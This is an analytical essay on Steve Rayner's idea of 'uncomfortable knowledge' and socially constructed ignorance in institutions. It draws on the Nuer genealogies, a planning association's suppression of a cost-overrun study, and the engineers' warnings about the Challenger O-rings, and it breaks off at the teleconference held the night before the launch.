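# Socially constructed ignorance and the uncomfortable knowledge that institutions keep out of decisions

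## Rayner's question: why institutions do not know what some of their members know

Socially constructed ignorance is a failure to know something, or to take account of it, that results from how a group or institution organises itself. The facts are available, and often someone inside already knows them. For example, a firm might promise a customer a new booking system by March. By December the programmers know the date is impossible, and they say so to each other over lunch. But the monthly report to the board covers only money spent and features finished, and both look healthy, so the delay surprises the board in March. Nobody lied or hid a document. The managers' standard way of describing the project left out the most important fact, that the system could not be ready on time.

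In *Uncomfortable knowledge*, the anthropologist Steve Rayner (2012) asks why this kind of failure keeps happening in organisations full of competent people. One of his examples is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when hot gas escaped past a rubber seal, an O-ring, in one of the booster rockets and the seven people aboard died. Rayner counts the O-rings among many cases in which a later inquiry finds that people in one part of an organisation had the crucial information, but the decision-makers in another part could not "hear" it until too late.

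### A simplified world to act in

Rayner starts from the claim that the world is too complicated for anyone to act on all of it, so people and institutions build simplified versions, which have to be self-consistent. A transport ministry cannot plan a railway on the assumption that it will cost both two billion and four billion. Most of what the planners leave out is unnecessary, but some of it contradicts the version they are using, and they could not keep it without giving up that version. Rayner calls this uncomfortable knowledge, and writes in the abstract of *Uncomfortable knowledge* that it must be "expunged".

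Sarewitz (2020), in *Unknown Knowns*, finds this thought in William James, who observed that people would live in mental chaos if they absorbed every idea that challenged their existing view. Their usual response to really disruptive novelties, James wrote, is "to ignore them altogether". Rayner extends the point from individuals to institutions, where the person who ignores something and the person who knows it may never have met.

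Policy analysis begins simplifying a problem before anyone calculates anything, because choosing a purpose and choosing which features to measure both discard information. Saltelli and Giampietro (2016) point out in *The fallacy of evidence based policy* that analysts then tend to focus on finding the best option within what remains, so if the initial choice was poor, they solve the wrong problem very well. One of their examples is the economist Robert Lucas, who told the American Economic Association in 2003, five years before the financial crisis, that the "central problem of depression-prevention has been solved".

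Simplification is not in itself a fault. Every institution omits nearly everything, so a critic who wants to use Rayner's argument against one has to show that somebody knew the missing thing and that it mattered to the decision.

### The fourth box

Many people meet Rayner's idea through a press conference given by Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary. On 12 February 2002, a reporter asked him whether there was evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. In his answer, which KMWorld's *Beyond the Unknown Unknowns* reproduces, Rumsfeld distinguished known knowns, the things we know we know; known unknowns, the things we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know".

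Rumsfeld spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Rayner added the remaining combination, unknown knowns, but he was not the first to include it. Smithson's *How can we know unknown unknowns?* traces all four categories to a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin, nine years before Rumsfeld spoke.

Smithson also remarks that the phrase "unknown knowns" puzzles people, since it seems impossible not to know what is known. The phrase makes sense if the two words refer to different people. An unknown known is then something that somebody in the society or organisation knows but that the people making the decision do not take into account.

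An event from January 2020 provides examples for three of the boxes. Breakthrough Journal's *Uncomfortable Knowledge*, the introduction to an issue in Rayner's memory, recalls that on the day he died the United States announced that it would screen arrivals from China for the new coronavirus. No test existed, so officials could do little more than ask passengers how they felt. People can name an unknown unknown only in retrospect, so the example below comes from the history of chemistry.

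| | Somebody has the knowledge | Nobody has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-makers take account of this** | *Known known:* a new virus was spreading in China | *Known unknown:* whether people without symptoms could pass it on |
| **Decision-makers do not take account of this** | *Unknown known:* asking passengers whether they felt well would not stop it | *Unknown unknown:* in the 1930s, the harm that the new chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants would do to the ozone layer |

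The lower left box is based on a guess. The journal's editors think it "doubtful" that anyone carrying out the screening expected it to work, but offer no testimony from the screeners.

Writers define this box differently. For the Breakthrough Journal it holds the things we know but pretend we don't, and for Sarewitz the things we don't admit that we know. Both wordings suggest that someone is concealing what they know. Rayner's own definition, as Saltelli and Giampietro quote it, covers things that societies or institutions "actively exclude because they threaten to undermine key organizational arrangements". This can happen without any individual pretending, as it did with the board waiting for its booking system. Rayner's wording is more useful because it covers such cases as well as deliberate concealment.

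Some cases can't be classified without argument. If no economist in 2003 suspected a crash was possible, then the crash was an unknown unknown and Lucas was merely unlucky. If some economists had seen the danger but the profession's favoured models excluded it, the crash belongs in Rayner's category of uncomfortable knowledge. Saltelli and Giampietro seem to favour the second reading, since they call it an elephant in the room. Only the record of who warned whom, and when, could settle the matter.

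### Rayner and the Boulder talk

Rayner (1953–2020) trained as a political anthropologist at University College London, supervised by Mary Douglas, whose research on the cultural basis of risk perception he continued. His doctoral thesis was on the cosmologies of far-left organisations, according to the University of Oxford's obituary. He then spent years working in American government laboratories, first at Oak Ridge and later as chief scientist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, before moving to Columbia University and finally to Oxford, where he founded an institute for the study of science and society. Keble College's *Professor Steve Rayner (1953-2020)* (2020) records that he called himself an "undisciplined" scholar.

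Rayner was best known for his work on climate policy, where his views were unpopular with many of his colleagues. He did not expect more climate science alone to settle the political conflict over what to do, and he warned against binding international agreements that gave an illusion of action while changing little. In 2007 he co-wrote a paper calling for a replacement for the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on greenhouse gas emissions.

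Rayner's article on uncomfortable knowledge began as a keynote lecture. His friend, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., had taken a narrow boat up the Thames with him and Sarewitz in 2007, and Rayner had complained that running an institute left him too little time to write. By Pielke's account, he later invited Rayner to give the lecture at the University of Colorado in Boulder, on condition that it present new thinking. Pielke had it recorded without telling Rayner, then emailed him the transcript as the first draft of his next paper.

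*Steve Rayner Speaking Today at CIRES!* (Pielke, 2009) announced the talk for 23 October, titled "The Problem of Uncomfortable Knowledge in Science Policy Debates". The abstract listed examples of people shutting evidence out of policy debate, including self-censorship by working groups of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, campaigning organisations' refusal to consider alternatives to Kyoto, and the Science in Society programme of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. Rayner had directed that programme until the year before, so he was willing to look for the pattern in work he had led. But he was also a party to the Kyoto dispute, and the knowledge he thought campaigners were shutting out was partly his own argument. It is always tempting to call one's own neglected opinion uncomfortable knowledge, so anyone who uses the term is open to that suspicion.

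The journal *Economy and Society* published the finished article in 2012 in a special issue on the sociology of ignorance, and Routledge republished the article as a book chapter in 2014. The field studies how ignorance comes about and whom it serves. The issue's editor, Linsey McGoey, was mainly interested in how people use ignorance as a resource, which is the subject of her *Strategic unknowns* (McGoey, 2012). Rayner put more emphasis on how people ordinarily make sense of the world, and he called the strategies he described "implicit". His article offers concepts and illustrations but does not measure how often institutions behave this way. Most of the systematic evidence comes from later researchers.

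### What counts as an institution

Anthropologists use "institution" more broadly than most people do, to cover settled rules and shared categories such as marriage, property or a system of accounts, as well as organisations with staff and offices. One of Rayner's examples is the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people of South Sudan whose claims to cattle depend on kinship. Certain ancestors have "disappeared" from the genealogies that the Nuer remember, and Rayner writes that the system of cattle rights would unravel if they were remembered. No organisation decided to forget these ancestors. The rules about cattle make some ancestors worth remembering and others awkward, and over the generations people forget the awkward ones.

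The wider sense matters because a category can exclude knowledge without anyone deciding to exclude it, as the two columns in the firm's monthly report did.

The gap between an institution and its members can be easier to see where there is a chain of command. In *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge*, Flyvbjerg (2013) describes how the American Planning Association (APA), the professional body for American planners, handled a study that he and two colleagues published in its journal in 2002. The three examined 258 transport projects worth 90 billion dollars. They found that rail projects ran 45 per cent over their estimates on average, and argued that deliberate misrepresentation explained the pattern better than error did. The APA's press officer found the results "very newsworthy" and planned a press conference and exclusives with major newspapers. Then he consulted his superiors,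 who told him not to promote the study at all. One worry he passed on was that "planners will be among the guilty". A former APA official reported that the staff were still anxious to publicise the work.

Some people at the APA knew about the cost estimates. Its journal had accepted the finding and its press officer admired it, but the association itself would not publicize it. Flyvbjerg was a party to this dispute, and the press officer later gave a milder explanation, that the article was going to get coverage without the APA's help. Flyvbjerg replies that this does not fit what the APA told him at the time. Even on the milder account, the association would not publicize a finding that some of its own people thought worth telling the public.

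### Wicked problems

Rayner meant his concept to connect two older ones, the clumsy solution and the wicked problem. A clumsy solution is a course of action that parties accept for different and even conflicting reasons. The idea of a wicked problem comes from urban planning. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that social problems have no solutions "in the sense of definitive and objective answers", and that in a society of many values it makes little sense to call a policy correct or false. They listed ten marks of a wicked problem, which Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* sets out, and Rayner adopts a few of them.

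The most important feature of wicked problems for Rayner's purposes is that people define them in competing ways, and the information they need depends on the solution they have in mind. In a large city with a homelessness problem, for example, an official who thinks the answer is more housing will want figures on rents and empty flats. One who favours treatment for addiction will want clinic records, and one who favours policing will want arrest figures. They therefore cannot collect "the facts" first and then choose a policy. There is also no stopping rule, a point at which they can be sure they have understood enough. Every cause has further causes, so each wicked problem looks like a symptom of another. Such problems also persist, and Rayner compares them to chronic conditions that people manage more or less well. He suggests, half-seriously, that when politicians declare a metaphorical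 war on something, as they have on cancer, terror and poverty, it is probably a wicked problem.

Uncomfortable knowledge does the most damage here. An agency that has committed to one solution has in effect also decided which facts are relevant, so its officials can in good faith dismiss facts that favour a rival solution as irrelevant. This also makes the charge of ignorance hard to prove, because a critic who accuses the agency of leaving out something crucial often defines the problem differently.

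### What is in dispute

Rayner describes four ways institutions keep out uncomfortable knowledge. In denial, they refuse or fail to acknowledge that a piece of information exists. In dismissal, they acknowledge it but reject it as wrong, minor or irrelevant. In diversion, they start an activity that draws attention away from the issue. In displacement, they manage a model or indicator of the problem instead of the problem itself.

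Whether these cases are all one phenomenon is an open question. Forgetting a Nuer ancestor has something in common with cancelling a press campaign, but it took generations and nobody ordered it, whereas senior people had the campaign cancelled within a few weeks. Scholars of organisations have not agreed on what they are studying. *Organised ignorance*, an editorial in the journal *ephemera*, quotes a 2023 review by Jalonen as saying that the fundamental question is still "what exactly is meant by ignorance in organisations".

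People also disagree about whether anyone can see such ignorance in time. Rayner's shuttle example depends on inquiries held after the disaster, when everyone knew which warning to look for. According to *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, research often arrives late partly because people who are busy suppressing knowledge are unlikely to discuss it with a researcher. However, in *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work*, Essén and Alvesson (2026) found that people at a university hospital who dismissed repeated warnings over a long period had to keep justifying this to themselves and those around them. This effort might leave traces that an outsider could notice while it is still going on.

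Rayner was cautious about his own remedy, clumsy solutions, which he wrote "may be at least one way to manage wicked problems". He started from the premise that institutions have to simplify in order to act. If so, no reform will let everything in, and whatever version of the world replaces the old one will also leave things out. Pielke made this point as a provocation in an Oxford lecture about ten years after the article appeared, telling an audience of experts that they too are in the business of socially constructing ignorance.

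## Can ignorance be socially constructed?

Whether the way a group organises itself can make it ignorant depends partly on what ignorance is, and philosophers have two main answers. Pierre Le Morvan defends the Standard View, that ignorance is a lack of knowledge. Rik Peels argues instead for the New View, that it is a lack of true belief. In Kubyshkina and Petrolo's (2020) formal version of the New View, a person is ignorant of p exactly when they have no true belief that p.

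The two views disagree about people who are right by luck. Suppose a director of the firm with the late booking system reads that the supplier's staff are on strike, and concludes that the system will miss its March date. There is no strike, but the programmers cannot finish on time. Her belief is true and she had a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would not call it knowledge. She is ignorant of the delay on the Standard View, but not on the New View. The New View suits Rayner's argument better, because he cares whether a truth gets into the decision, and the director would warn the customer.

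Pritchard, in *Ignorance and inquiry*, thinks both accounts are incomplete because ignorance also involves a failing of inquiry. On his view, a board that read its reports carefully and had no reason to doubt them might not count as ignorant. That would make blame part of the definition. Rayner wants to explain how such ignorance comes about, which is easier if the question of fault stays open.

Le Morvan also distinguishes people who have never come across a proposition from those who have but do not know that it is true. Peels doubts that the distinction is important. It has some practical use in an organisation, since a board that has heard of the delay but does not believe it needs to be convinced, not just told.

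### How a group can fail to know what a member knows

If the programmers know about the delay, it seems odd to say that the firm doesn't. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *How We Fail to Know*, describes group knowledge by how evenly the members hold it and how far each knows what the others know. A group can fall short on either.

If 200 of the firm's 210 employees know the date is impossible but the ten directors do not, the firm will still promise March. In Schwenkenbecher's examples, two people who plan to meet at a café will miss each other if either doesn't know the place, but a choir can perform even if a few singers never heard about the concert. Many decisions in organisations are like the café meeting because they need the agreement of a few particular people, and the ignorance of those few is enough to keep what others know out of the decision.

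Now suppose that all ten directors privately doubt the date, and each assumes that the other nine believe in it. None is ignorant of the delay, but each is wrong about what the others believe, so the board may well vote unanimously for March. A group can therefore act on a falsehood that none of its members accepts. Schwenkenbecher uses the term "public ignorance" for cases where most members of a group believe a truth and most do not realise that the others believe it too.

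The philosopher Seumas Miller objects that when many people simply lack the same belief, their ignorance is individual rather than collective. Schwenkenbecher doubts that the distinction matters much. It matters for Rayner because it concerns what caused the ignorance. Ten directors who each missed a news item because they were on holiday would be ignorant by coincidence. But if all ten missed the delay because they read the same monthly report, the firm's way of working produced their ignorance, even if they never spoke to one another.

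Peels and Lagewaard point out in *Group Ignorance* that an account of group ignorance must also allow for differences inside the group and for ignorance that crosses its boundary. The firm's customers, for example, share the directors' ignorance, but its programmers do not. According to *Ignorance*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Peels's 2023 book, his later account refers to a group's influential or operative members, which gives the right result for the firm.

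For Rayner's purposes, then, an institution is ignorant of a truth in a given decision when that truth plays no part in how the people with authority decide. This includes cases where the directors never heard of the delay, or heard of it but had forgotten it when they voted. It excludes cases where they know about the delay and hide it from the customer, since hiding it requires taking it into account.

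An institution doesn't need a mind for any of this. Mary Douglas, Rayner's old supervisor, titled her 1986 book *How Institutions Think*, then spent some effort correcting the impression the title made. "Well, of course the institutions don't think at all," she told a radio interviewer in Phillips's *Mary Douglas* (1989). She said that people who like an institution, or want to keep or change it, do the thinking.

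### An idea of ignorance, or the ignorance itself

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking complained that people who call something socially constructed often fail to say whether they mean an idea or the thing the idea is about. One of his examples is the woman refugee. The women who flee a war exist whatever anybody calls them. Officials, lawyers and charities have constructed the classification "woman refugee", which then affects the women, who learn what they must say and do to fit it. Hacking also thought that calling something constructed implies at least that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is.

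People can construct an idea of ignorance. A scientist who opens a grant application with the words "little is known about" is describing a gap and may be exaggerating it. *Constructing and Reconstructing Scientific Ignorance* (1993) examines such claims and argues that scientists, journalists, and others who borrow scientists' claims exaggerate or play down what is unknown to suit their own interests. But someone could claim that little is known about a subject even when nobody is ignorant of it.

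For Rayner's argument to hold, ignorance itself must be socially constructed. The board's ignorance must result from how the firm works, whether or not anyone calls it ignorance. But nobody constructed the unknown fact, since the programmers would have missed the March deadline under any reporting system.

For Hacking, a thing is constructed only if it could have been otherwise, but Rayner starts from the claim that every institution has to leave most things out. If so, ignorance in general is unavoidable, and calling it constructed would be misleading. Institutions could still leave out different things, so Rayner's thesis has to be about which things they leave out. A rough test is whether the same people, with the same budget but different rules, would have known. The firm, for example, could have added one line to the monthly report asking the programmers when they expected to finish.

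### The argument in four premises

Rayner did not set his reasoning out in numbered steps, but it can take this form:

1. In order to act, people and institutions need a simplified and self-consistent version of the world.
2. Making that version leaves out things that somebody already knows.
3. What gets left out follows a pattern, and the institution's needs shape the pattern.
4. Social practices keep the pattern in place as people come and go.

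Therefore some ignorance is socially made.

The abstract of *Uncomfortable knowledge* contains the first two premises in almost the same form. It also supports part of the third, since it singles out knowledge that contradicts the institution's version. The fourth rests on the paper's four strategies for keeping such knowledge away. The conclusion needs all four premises, because the first two alone show only that institutions, like everybody else, cannot attend to everything.

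### Is it only limited attention?

A sceptic might stop there. Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions in organisations, argued that people with limited time and attention "satisfice", which means that they search only until they find an option that is good enough, not the best one. Rayner cites Simon on this, but only to describe clumsy solutions. If satisficing explains every omission, the third premise is unnecessary.

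The two explanations lead to different expectations. If attention is the only limit, institutions should use information that is easy to obtain and important to the decision. If Rayner is right, they should still keep some of it out because it conflicts with something they rely on. The American Planning Association's refusal to promote Flyvbjerg's study of transport costs looks like such a case, since its press officer had already planned the publicity and the study therefore had its attention. Nobody has shown that the association would have promoted an equally striking study that reflected well on planners, so the case favours Rayner's explanation but does not settle the question.

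Simon's account already has a social element, so it is not quite a rival to Rayner's. He knew that organisations steer their members' attention by dividing up the work and deciding who gets which messages. By his reasoning, a firm can be ignorant just because it sends the programmers' estimates to the wrong office. Rayner adds that people sometimes keep information out because of what it would upset. Douglas described how this might happen in one person's head. She told Phillips that people accept or reject an important new idea according to how they think it would affect the institution they like.

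The second premise needs a small correction. Only the version of the world that people use for a particular decision has to be self-consistent. A whole institution does not have to be, and large ones rarely are. The firm's sales department may be working to a March date while its programmers plan for June. Knowledge can therefore be excluded from a decision while remaining in daily use elsewhere in the institution.

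### The missing Nuer ancestors

Rayner illustrates the third premise with the Nuer. Evans-Pritchard (1940), in *The Nuer*, reported that all their main clans traced themselves back ten to twelve generations to a founder. The tree under which mankind was supposed to have begun had still been standing a few years earlier. He saw no reason to think that the Nuer had come into existence so recently, and concluded that names were dropping out of the line as new generations joined it, so the remembered past stayed about the same length.

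His argument for this is partly arithmetic. A Nuer man could reliably name his forebears for four or five steps, up to the founder of the smallest lineage he belonged to. Small lineages sat inside larger ones, with four levels below the clan, and each founder had once belonged to the latest generation of a small lineage. If lineages had always been like those of the 1930s, four levels of at least four steps each would put at least sixteen steps between a clan's founder and the living. The Nuer remembered only ten to twelve, so they had forgotten at least four generations.

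Evans-Pritchard found that genealogies had to include the founders of branches, in a definite order, because they showed how living groups were related. In the Lou tribe, for example, people remembered three sons of the clan ancestor Denac, named Nyang, Bal and Dak, and the descendants of each formed the core of one large section of the tribe. People gradually forgot ancestors who had not founded such a group. Weak lines also attached themselves to strong ones, and people then remembered the weak line's founder as the son of a man who had really been his brother.

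The anthropologist John Barnes named this pattern "structural amnesia" in 1947, in a paper on collecting genealogies in an African society that traces descent through women. When he reprinted the passage in *Postscript* (1990), he remarked that the original journal had become hard to find, and that it was fitting for the source of a principle of amnesia to be forgotten. Barnes thought the same happens in many parts of the world, including his own society. Douglas suggested that this is because people remember best what they can use to make claims on each other. She guessed that people can name their grandfathers' brothers more easily than their grandmothers' sisters, because more privileges and duties have come down through men.

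The link with cattle needs more care than Rayner gives it. Evans-Pritchard's explanation of the shortened genealogies is political. He argues that lineages provided a framework for relations between territorial groups, so people needed the names that marked the branches. The link with cattle comes from Douglas. According to *Duglas on How Institutions Decide Life and Death* (2023), a reader's notes on her book, she connects remembered ancestry with the reckoning of cattle that families hand over at marriage. She also argues that the Nuer remembered only as many ancestors as would keep everybody equal, while a royal house needs a longer line to support its claim. Rayner goes further, saying that remembering the lost ancestors would make the system of cattle rights unravel.

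The evidence for that last step is thin. Evans-Pritchard writes of the minor ancestors that "it is immaterial whether other names go in or not", and some of his informants included them while others left them out. If an elder could recite an extra name without anyone minding, the name was useless rather than dangerous. Douglas does claim that there was strong pressure against remembering certain names. This is more plausible for the merged lines, since a family that had become part of a stronger one might not welcome a reminder. But disuse is enough to explain most of the missing names. Forgotten ancestors are also a poor example of unknown knowns, because once the last person who remembered them had died, nobody in the society had the knowledge.

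Evans-Pritchard recorded something else that fits Rayner's thesis much better. People could refer to a Nuer village community by the name of its chief lineage, although that lineage's members were often a small minority of the residents. Many of the others were outsiders, some descended from the Dinka, a neighbouring people whom the Nuer raided. The outsiders knew their own descent, but in everyday talk they passed as members of the lineage, and they let visitors assume that they were. Evans-Pritchard wrote that anyone who alluded in public to a man's Dinka origin ran a grave risk of being clubbed. People therefore had knowledge that conflicted with how the community described itself, and they risked punishment for mentioning it.

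Anthropologists have since criticised studies of this period for treating Nuer society as if it never changed, and the arithmetic depends on lineages having kept the same form for centuries. Even so, the Nuer case supports the third premise, because their social arrangements predict which ancestors they would remember or forget.

Douglas thought that scientists forget in much the same way. Her example was the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who learned from anthropologists to think of memory as social and planned to study it in a social setting. He then dropped both the plan and the ideas behind it. A good method, she observed, "can ruin the career of a theory that cannot use it". A pattern of exclusion might arise this way without anyone feeling threatened, because researchers follow the questions that their experiments can answer and forget the others.

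### Explaining forgetting by its benefits

Even if forgetting helped the Nuer live together, that would not show that they forgot because it helped. The benefit may have been accidental, and since it came after the forgetting, it could not have caused it unless something connected the two. The social theorist Jon Elster raised this objection to functional explanations, which account for a practice by its good effects on the group.

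Elster allowed that such an explanation could work if it met certain conditions, which Hacking listed in his December 1986 review of Douglas's *How Institutions Think* in the *London Review of Books*. The practice must have an effect that benefits the group. The people responsible must neither intend the effect nor recognise that their behaviour causes it. The effect must also keep the practice going through a feedback loop.

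Hacking made up an example to illustrate this. Well-off English fathers used to send disgraced or unwanted sons to the colonies on a regular allowance. He supposed that these "remittance men" were dull, loyal and well funded, and so weakened any wish for independence. The more unruly a colony became, the more attractive it was as a place of exile, and the more such men it received. John Pepall, a reader in Toronto, wrote in to say that in Canada the remittance men had made people despise the English upper class, and so had encouraged independence. Hacking had offered the story only for its logical form, but the exchange shows how easy it is to invent a plausible function, and that the opposite one may be just as plausible.

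Douglas accepted Elster's conditions and tried to meet them. Her test case was a group that has no strong leader, insists on equality and faces constant threats from members to leave. She offered three linked functional explanations of how it could hold together. Hacking admired the book but thought this part was a disaster. In the first explanation, Douglas had put the thing to be explained where the consequence should be. The second had its feedback loop in the wrong place, which Hacking could correct, but he could not make sense of the loop in the third.

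Her other reply is better. People find uncertainty hard to bear, so they want order and coherence and have their own reasons to protect a familiar way of seeing things. This mechanism works through individuals, and it removes the need for a functional explanation based on the institution's benefit.

The Nuer case can also be explained without appealing to a function. When families argue over a marriage payment or a feud, they mention the ancestors who bear on the claim. Children hear those names often and the others rarely, and after a few generations the others are forgotten. Each step is an ordinary fact about memory and conversation. The result may well be convenient for the society, but the explanation does not depend on that.

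In organisations, ignorance is often a side effect of a practice that somebody adopted for a local purpose. *Institutions, functions, purposes* (2008) gives the example of double-entry bookkeeping, which owners adopted to keep the people handling their money honest. It also mentions the rules that kept unneeded workers on nineteenth-century railways, which served the workers. Nobody designed either practice for the good of the whole. Perhaps the firm's finance director chose the columns of the monthly report years ago to catch overspending, and the absence of a finishing date is a side effect.

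A proper functional claim is still possible, but it needs historical evidence. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece describes what such a claim would require for white ignorance, the term for certain patterns of ignorance that bear on racial injustice. Such ignorance would count as functional if past instances contributed to injustice and that contribution explains why the ignorance continues. Likewise, a critic who accuses an agency of needing its ignorance would have to show that earlier ignorance protected the agency, and that this protection is why people there are still ignorant.

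This weakens the third premise. What gets left out reflects the purposes and habits of people in the institution, and sometimes their attachment to it. Rayner's article gives examples, but no mechanism, for the further claim that it also reflects what the institution needs to survive.

The fourth premise is easier to defend, because the practices that maintain ignorance are easy to identify. A new director inherits the monthly report and reads the same two columns as the previous director did. A Nuer child learns the names that adults use, and learns not to mention a neighbour's Dinka grandfather.

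### Does it make truth relative?

When writers call something socially constructed, some readers suspect that they will next deny that there are facts. Douglas drew on two thinkers who give those readers some reason for suspicion. The sociologist Emile Durkheim argued that the categories of what he called primitive peoples mirror their social order, though he exempted science. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish medical scientist, extended the idea to science in 1935. He wrote that a community's "thought-style" exerts "an absolutely compulsive force" on its members' thinking, and that they cannot depart from it.

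Rayner's thesis cannot be true if Fleck was right that nobody in a community can depart from its shared way of thinking, because the thesis requires somebody inside the institution to know the awkward thing. It also requires that there be a truth to know. The thesis concerns a failure to take in something that somebody else knows, and the programmers can know about the delay only if there is a delay. If each department had its own truth, the directors would be right about March according to theirs, and there would be no ignorance to explain.

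Relevance does vary with people's purposes. Whether the Challenger's O-rings would seal depended on rubber and hot gas, but whether a fact should have reached a decision is partly a judgement about what the decision is for. With a wicked problem, people may never agree on that purpose. Douglas faced a similar worry about justice, and replied that one can compare systems of justice objectively, for instance by asking whether they are coherent and free of arbitrary rules. Hacking answered in the London Review of Books that some coherent, efficient and well-informed systems in history were monstrous. His point also applies to institutional knowledge, because an agency's picture of the world can be consistent and full of accurate data and still omit what matters most to the people the agency affects.

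### The version that survives

A strong version of the thesis is that institutions produce ignorance because they need it. The argument does not establish this. To establish it, a critic would have to find, in each case, either a feedback mechanism or people who knowingly act to protect the institution.

A weaker version of the claim is defensible. Some true and relevant information is available to an institution but plays no part in its decisions because of rules, categories and habits that its members keep up for reasons of their own, and the same people would have used it under different arrangements. This is an empirical claim and can be false in a particular case. The firm's board clearly fits, because one extra line in a report would have told it about the delay. The silence about Dinka descent fits too. The lost ancestors show that social life can determine what people forget, but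 they don't fit this version because no rearrangement could now bring the names back.

In this version, the information does not have to be threatening. The finance director had nothing against finishing dates when he drew up his columns, and would probably have added a column for them if anybody had asked. Rayner was more interested in cases where people would have refused to include the information.

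## What makes knowledge uncomfortable

Rayner defines uncomfortable knowledge as knowledge that people or organisations find disagreeable because it may challenge their values, self-image, organising principles or claim to legitimacy (paraphrased by Gatzweiler, Frey-Heger and Ronzani, 2022, in *Grand challenges and business education*).

### Knowledge out of place

The idea comes from Mary Douglas's *Purity and Danger* (1966), a study of why societies regard certain things as polluting. Fardon's *Mary Douglas: An Intellectual Biography* traces her mature work partly to her convent education and her early research in central Africa. Douglas adopted an old description of dirt as matter out of place. She observed that shoes are not dirty in themselves, but they are dirty on the dining table. People can call something dirty only if it disturbs an order they already have.

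In *Uncomfortable knowledge*, Rayner applies this to information, describing "knowledge out of place" as a kind of pollution, on the boundary between what an organisation can and cannot know. An engineer's estimate that a railway will cost four billion pounds does no harm in her notebook, but it may stop the project if she reads it out at the meeting called to approve the railway for two billion.

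Rayner names two dangers of uncomfortable knowledge. Admitting it may undermine the principles on which a society or organisation runs, and his example is the Nuer's forgotten ancestors. Excluding it may harm the institution or expose it to the charge that it should have known, as with the O-rings on the space shuttle, his second example. A single fact can pose both dangers, as the four-billion estimate does for the planners, who may lose their railway if they admit it and may have to explain the overrun to a committee of inquiry if they don't.

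He also mentions a source of discomfort other than facts about the outside world. In a passage that Gatzweiler and colleagues quote, he writes that knowledge may reveal that parties who seem to have agreed "actually remain divided". Suppose two parties on a city council both vote for a "sustainable" transport plan, one because it expects fewer cars and the other because it expects new roads for electric ones. A consultant who asked each party what it thought it had voted for would embarrass both and could end their agreement.

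### A test for uncomfortable knowledge

Rayner writes that information presenting either danger counts as uncomfortable. Taken literally, this is too generous, because any neglected fact that later did damage would qualify, including the late booking system. The abstract of his article is stricter and requires that the knowledge be in tension with the institution's version of the world. On the stricter reading, knowledge is uncomfortable for an institution making a particular decision if it meets three conditions:

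1. It is available: somebody in the institution, or within easy reach of it, already knows it.
2. It is relevant: it could change what a reasonable person would decide.
3. It is in conflict with an organising principle: people could not take it into account without giving up, or openly breaking, a rule, value or agreement that the institution relies on.

The delay to the firm's booking system meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since the directors could move the date and apologise. If the firm had obtained a bank loan by swearing that the system would be ready in March, the same delay would be uncomfortable.

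Bad news is often not uncomfortable knowledge in this sense. When a supplier raises its prices by a tenth, the directors will be annoyed, but nothing they stand for depended on the old price, so they will enter the new one in the budget and argue about who pays.

A trade secret doesn't count as uncomfortable knowledge either, because it isn't kept out of the company's own decisions. A soft drinks company may hide its recipe from competitors, but the people who decide how to make the drink know the recipe and use it. The company's decisions would not be fully informed, however, if its safety committee had never learned of one of the ingredients.

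A false rumour that the finance director is stealing is not knowledge, but it could threaten the whole firm, and people might hush it up just as they would a true report. They may be unable to tell whether it is true, so an institution's resistance to a claim is not evidence for the claim.

Some facts would be very awkward for an institution, but nobody has looked for them. The firm's old booking system may have been overcharging customers for years, for example, but nobody knows this if nobody has checked. The case is harder to classify when people have all the data but have never put them together, which is part of what happened with the O-rings.

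### What the engineers knew about the O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments that workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, with the second meant as a backup. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

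The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found written warnings going back nine years. In a 1977 test the booster joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol's designers had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". In December 1982 Marshall officially accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and it reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. A headquarters official then signed a waiver that allowed flights to continue. Several managers still believed the joint had a backup in all but exceptional cases.

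Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol later calculated that this kind of damage could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and showed in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Managers accepted erosion as a normal part of flying on the basis of that margin of about five per cent. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and apparently never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight that followed.

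Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When people see a departure from what they expected and no disaster follows, they come to regard it as normal. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared the process to Russian roulette, since people took each safe flight as a reason to worry less about the next one.

Cold weather became a concern in January 1985, when a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature yet. Hot gas got past the first ring in two joints between segments. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, testified that the grease between the rings was black "just like coal". Thiokol's engineers then squeezed a ring between two plates and moved the plates apart to imitate the joint's movement at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds,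 and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

In a memo that July, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In his account on the Online Ethics Center website, he recalls that his boss stamped the memo "company private" and that very few people saw it.

### The night before the launch

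On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted overnight temperatures as low as 18°F at the launch site in Florida. That evening, 34 people from NASA and Thiokol at three sites joined a teleconference about the cold, and many of them later testified to the Presidential Commission. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger with its O-rings below 53°F, because nobody had experience with anything colder.

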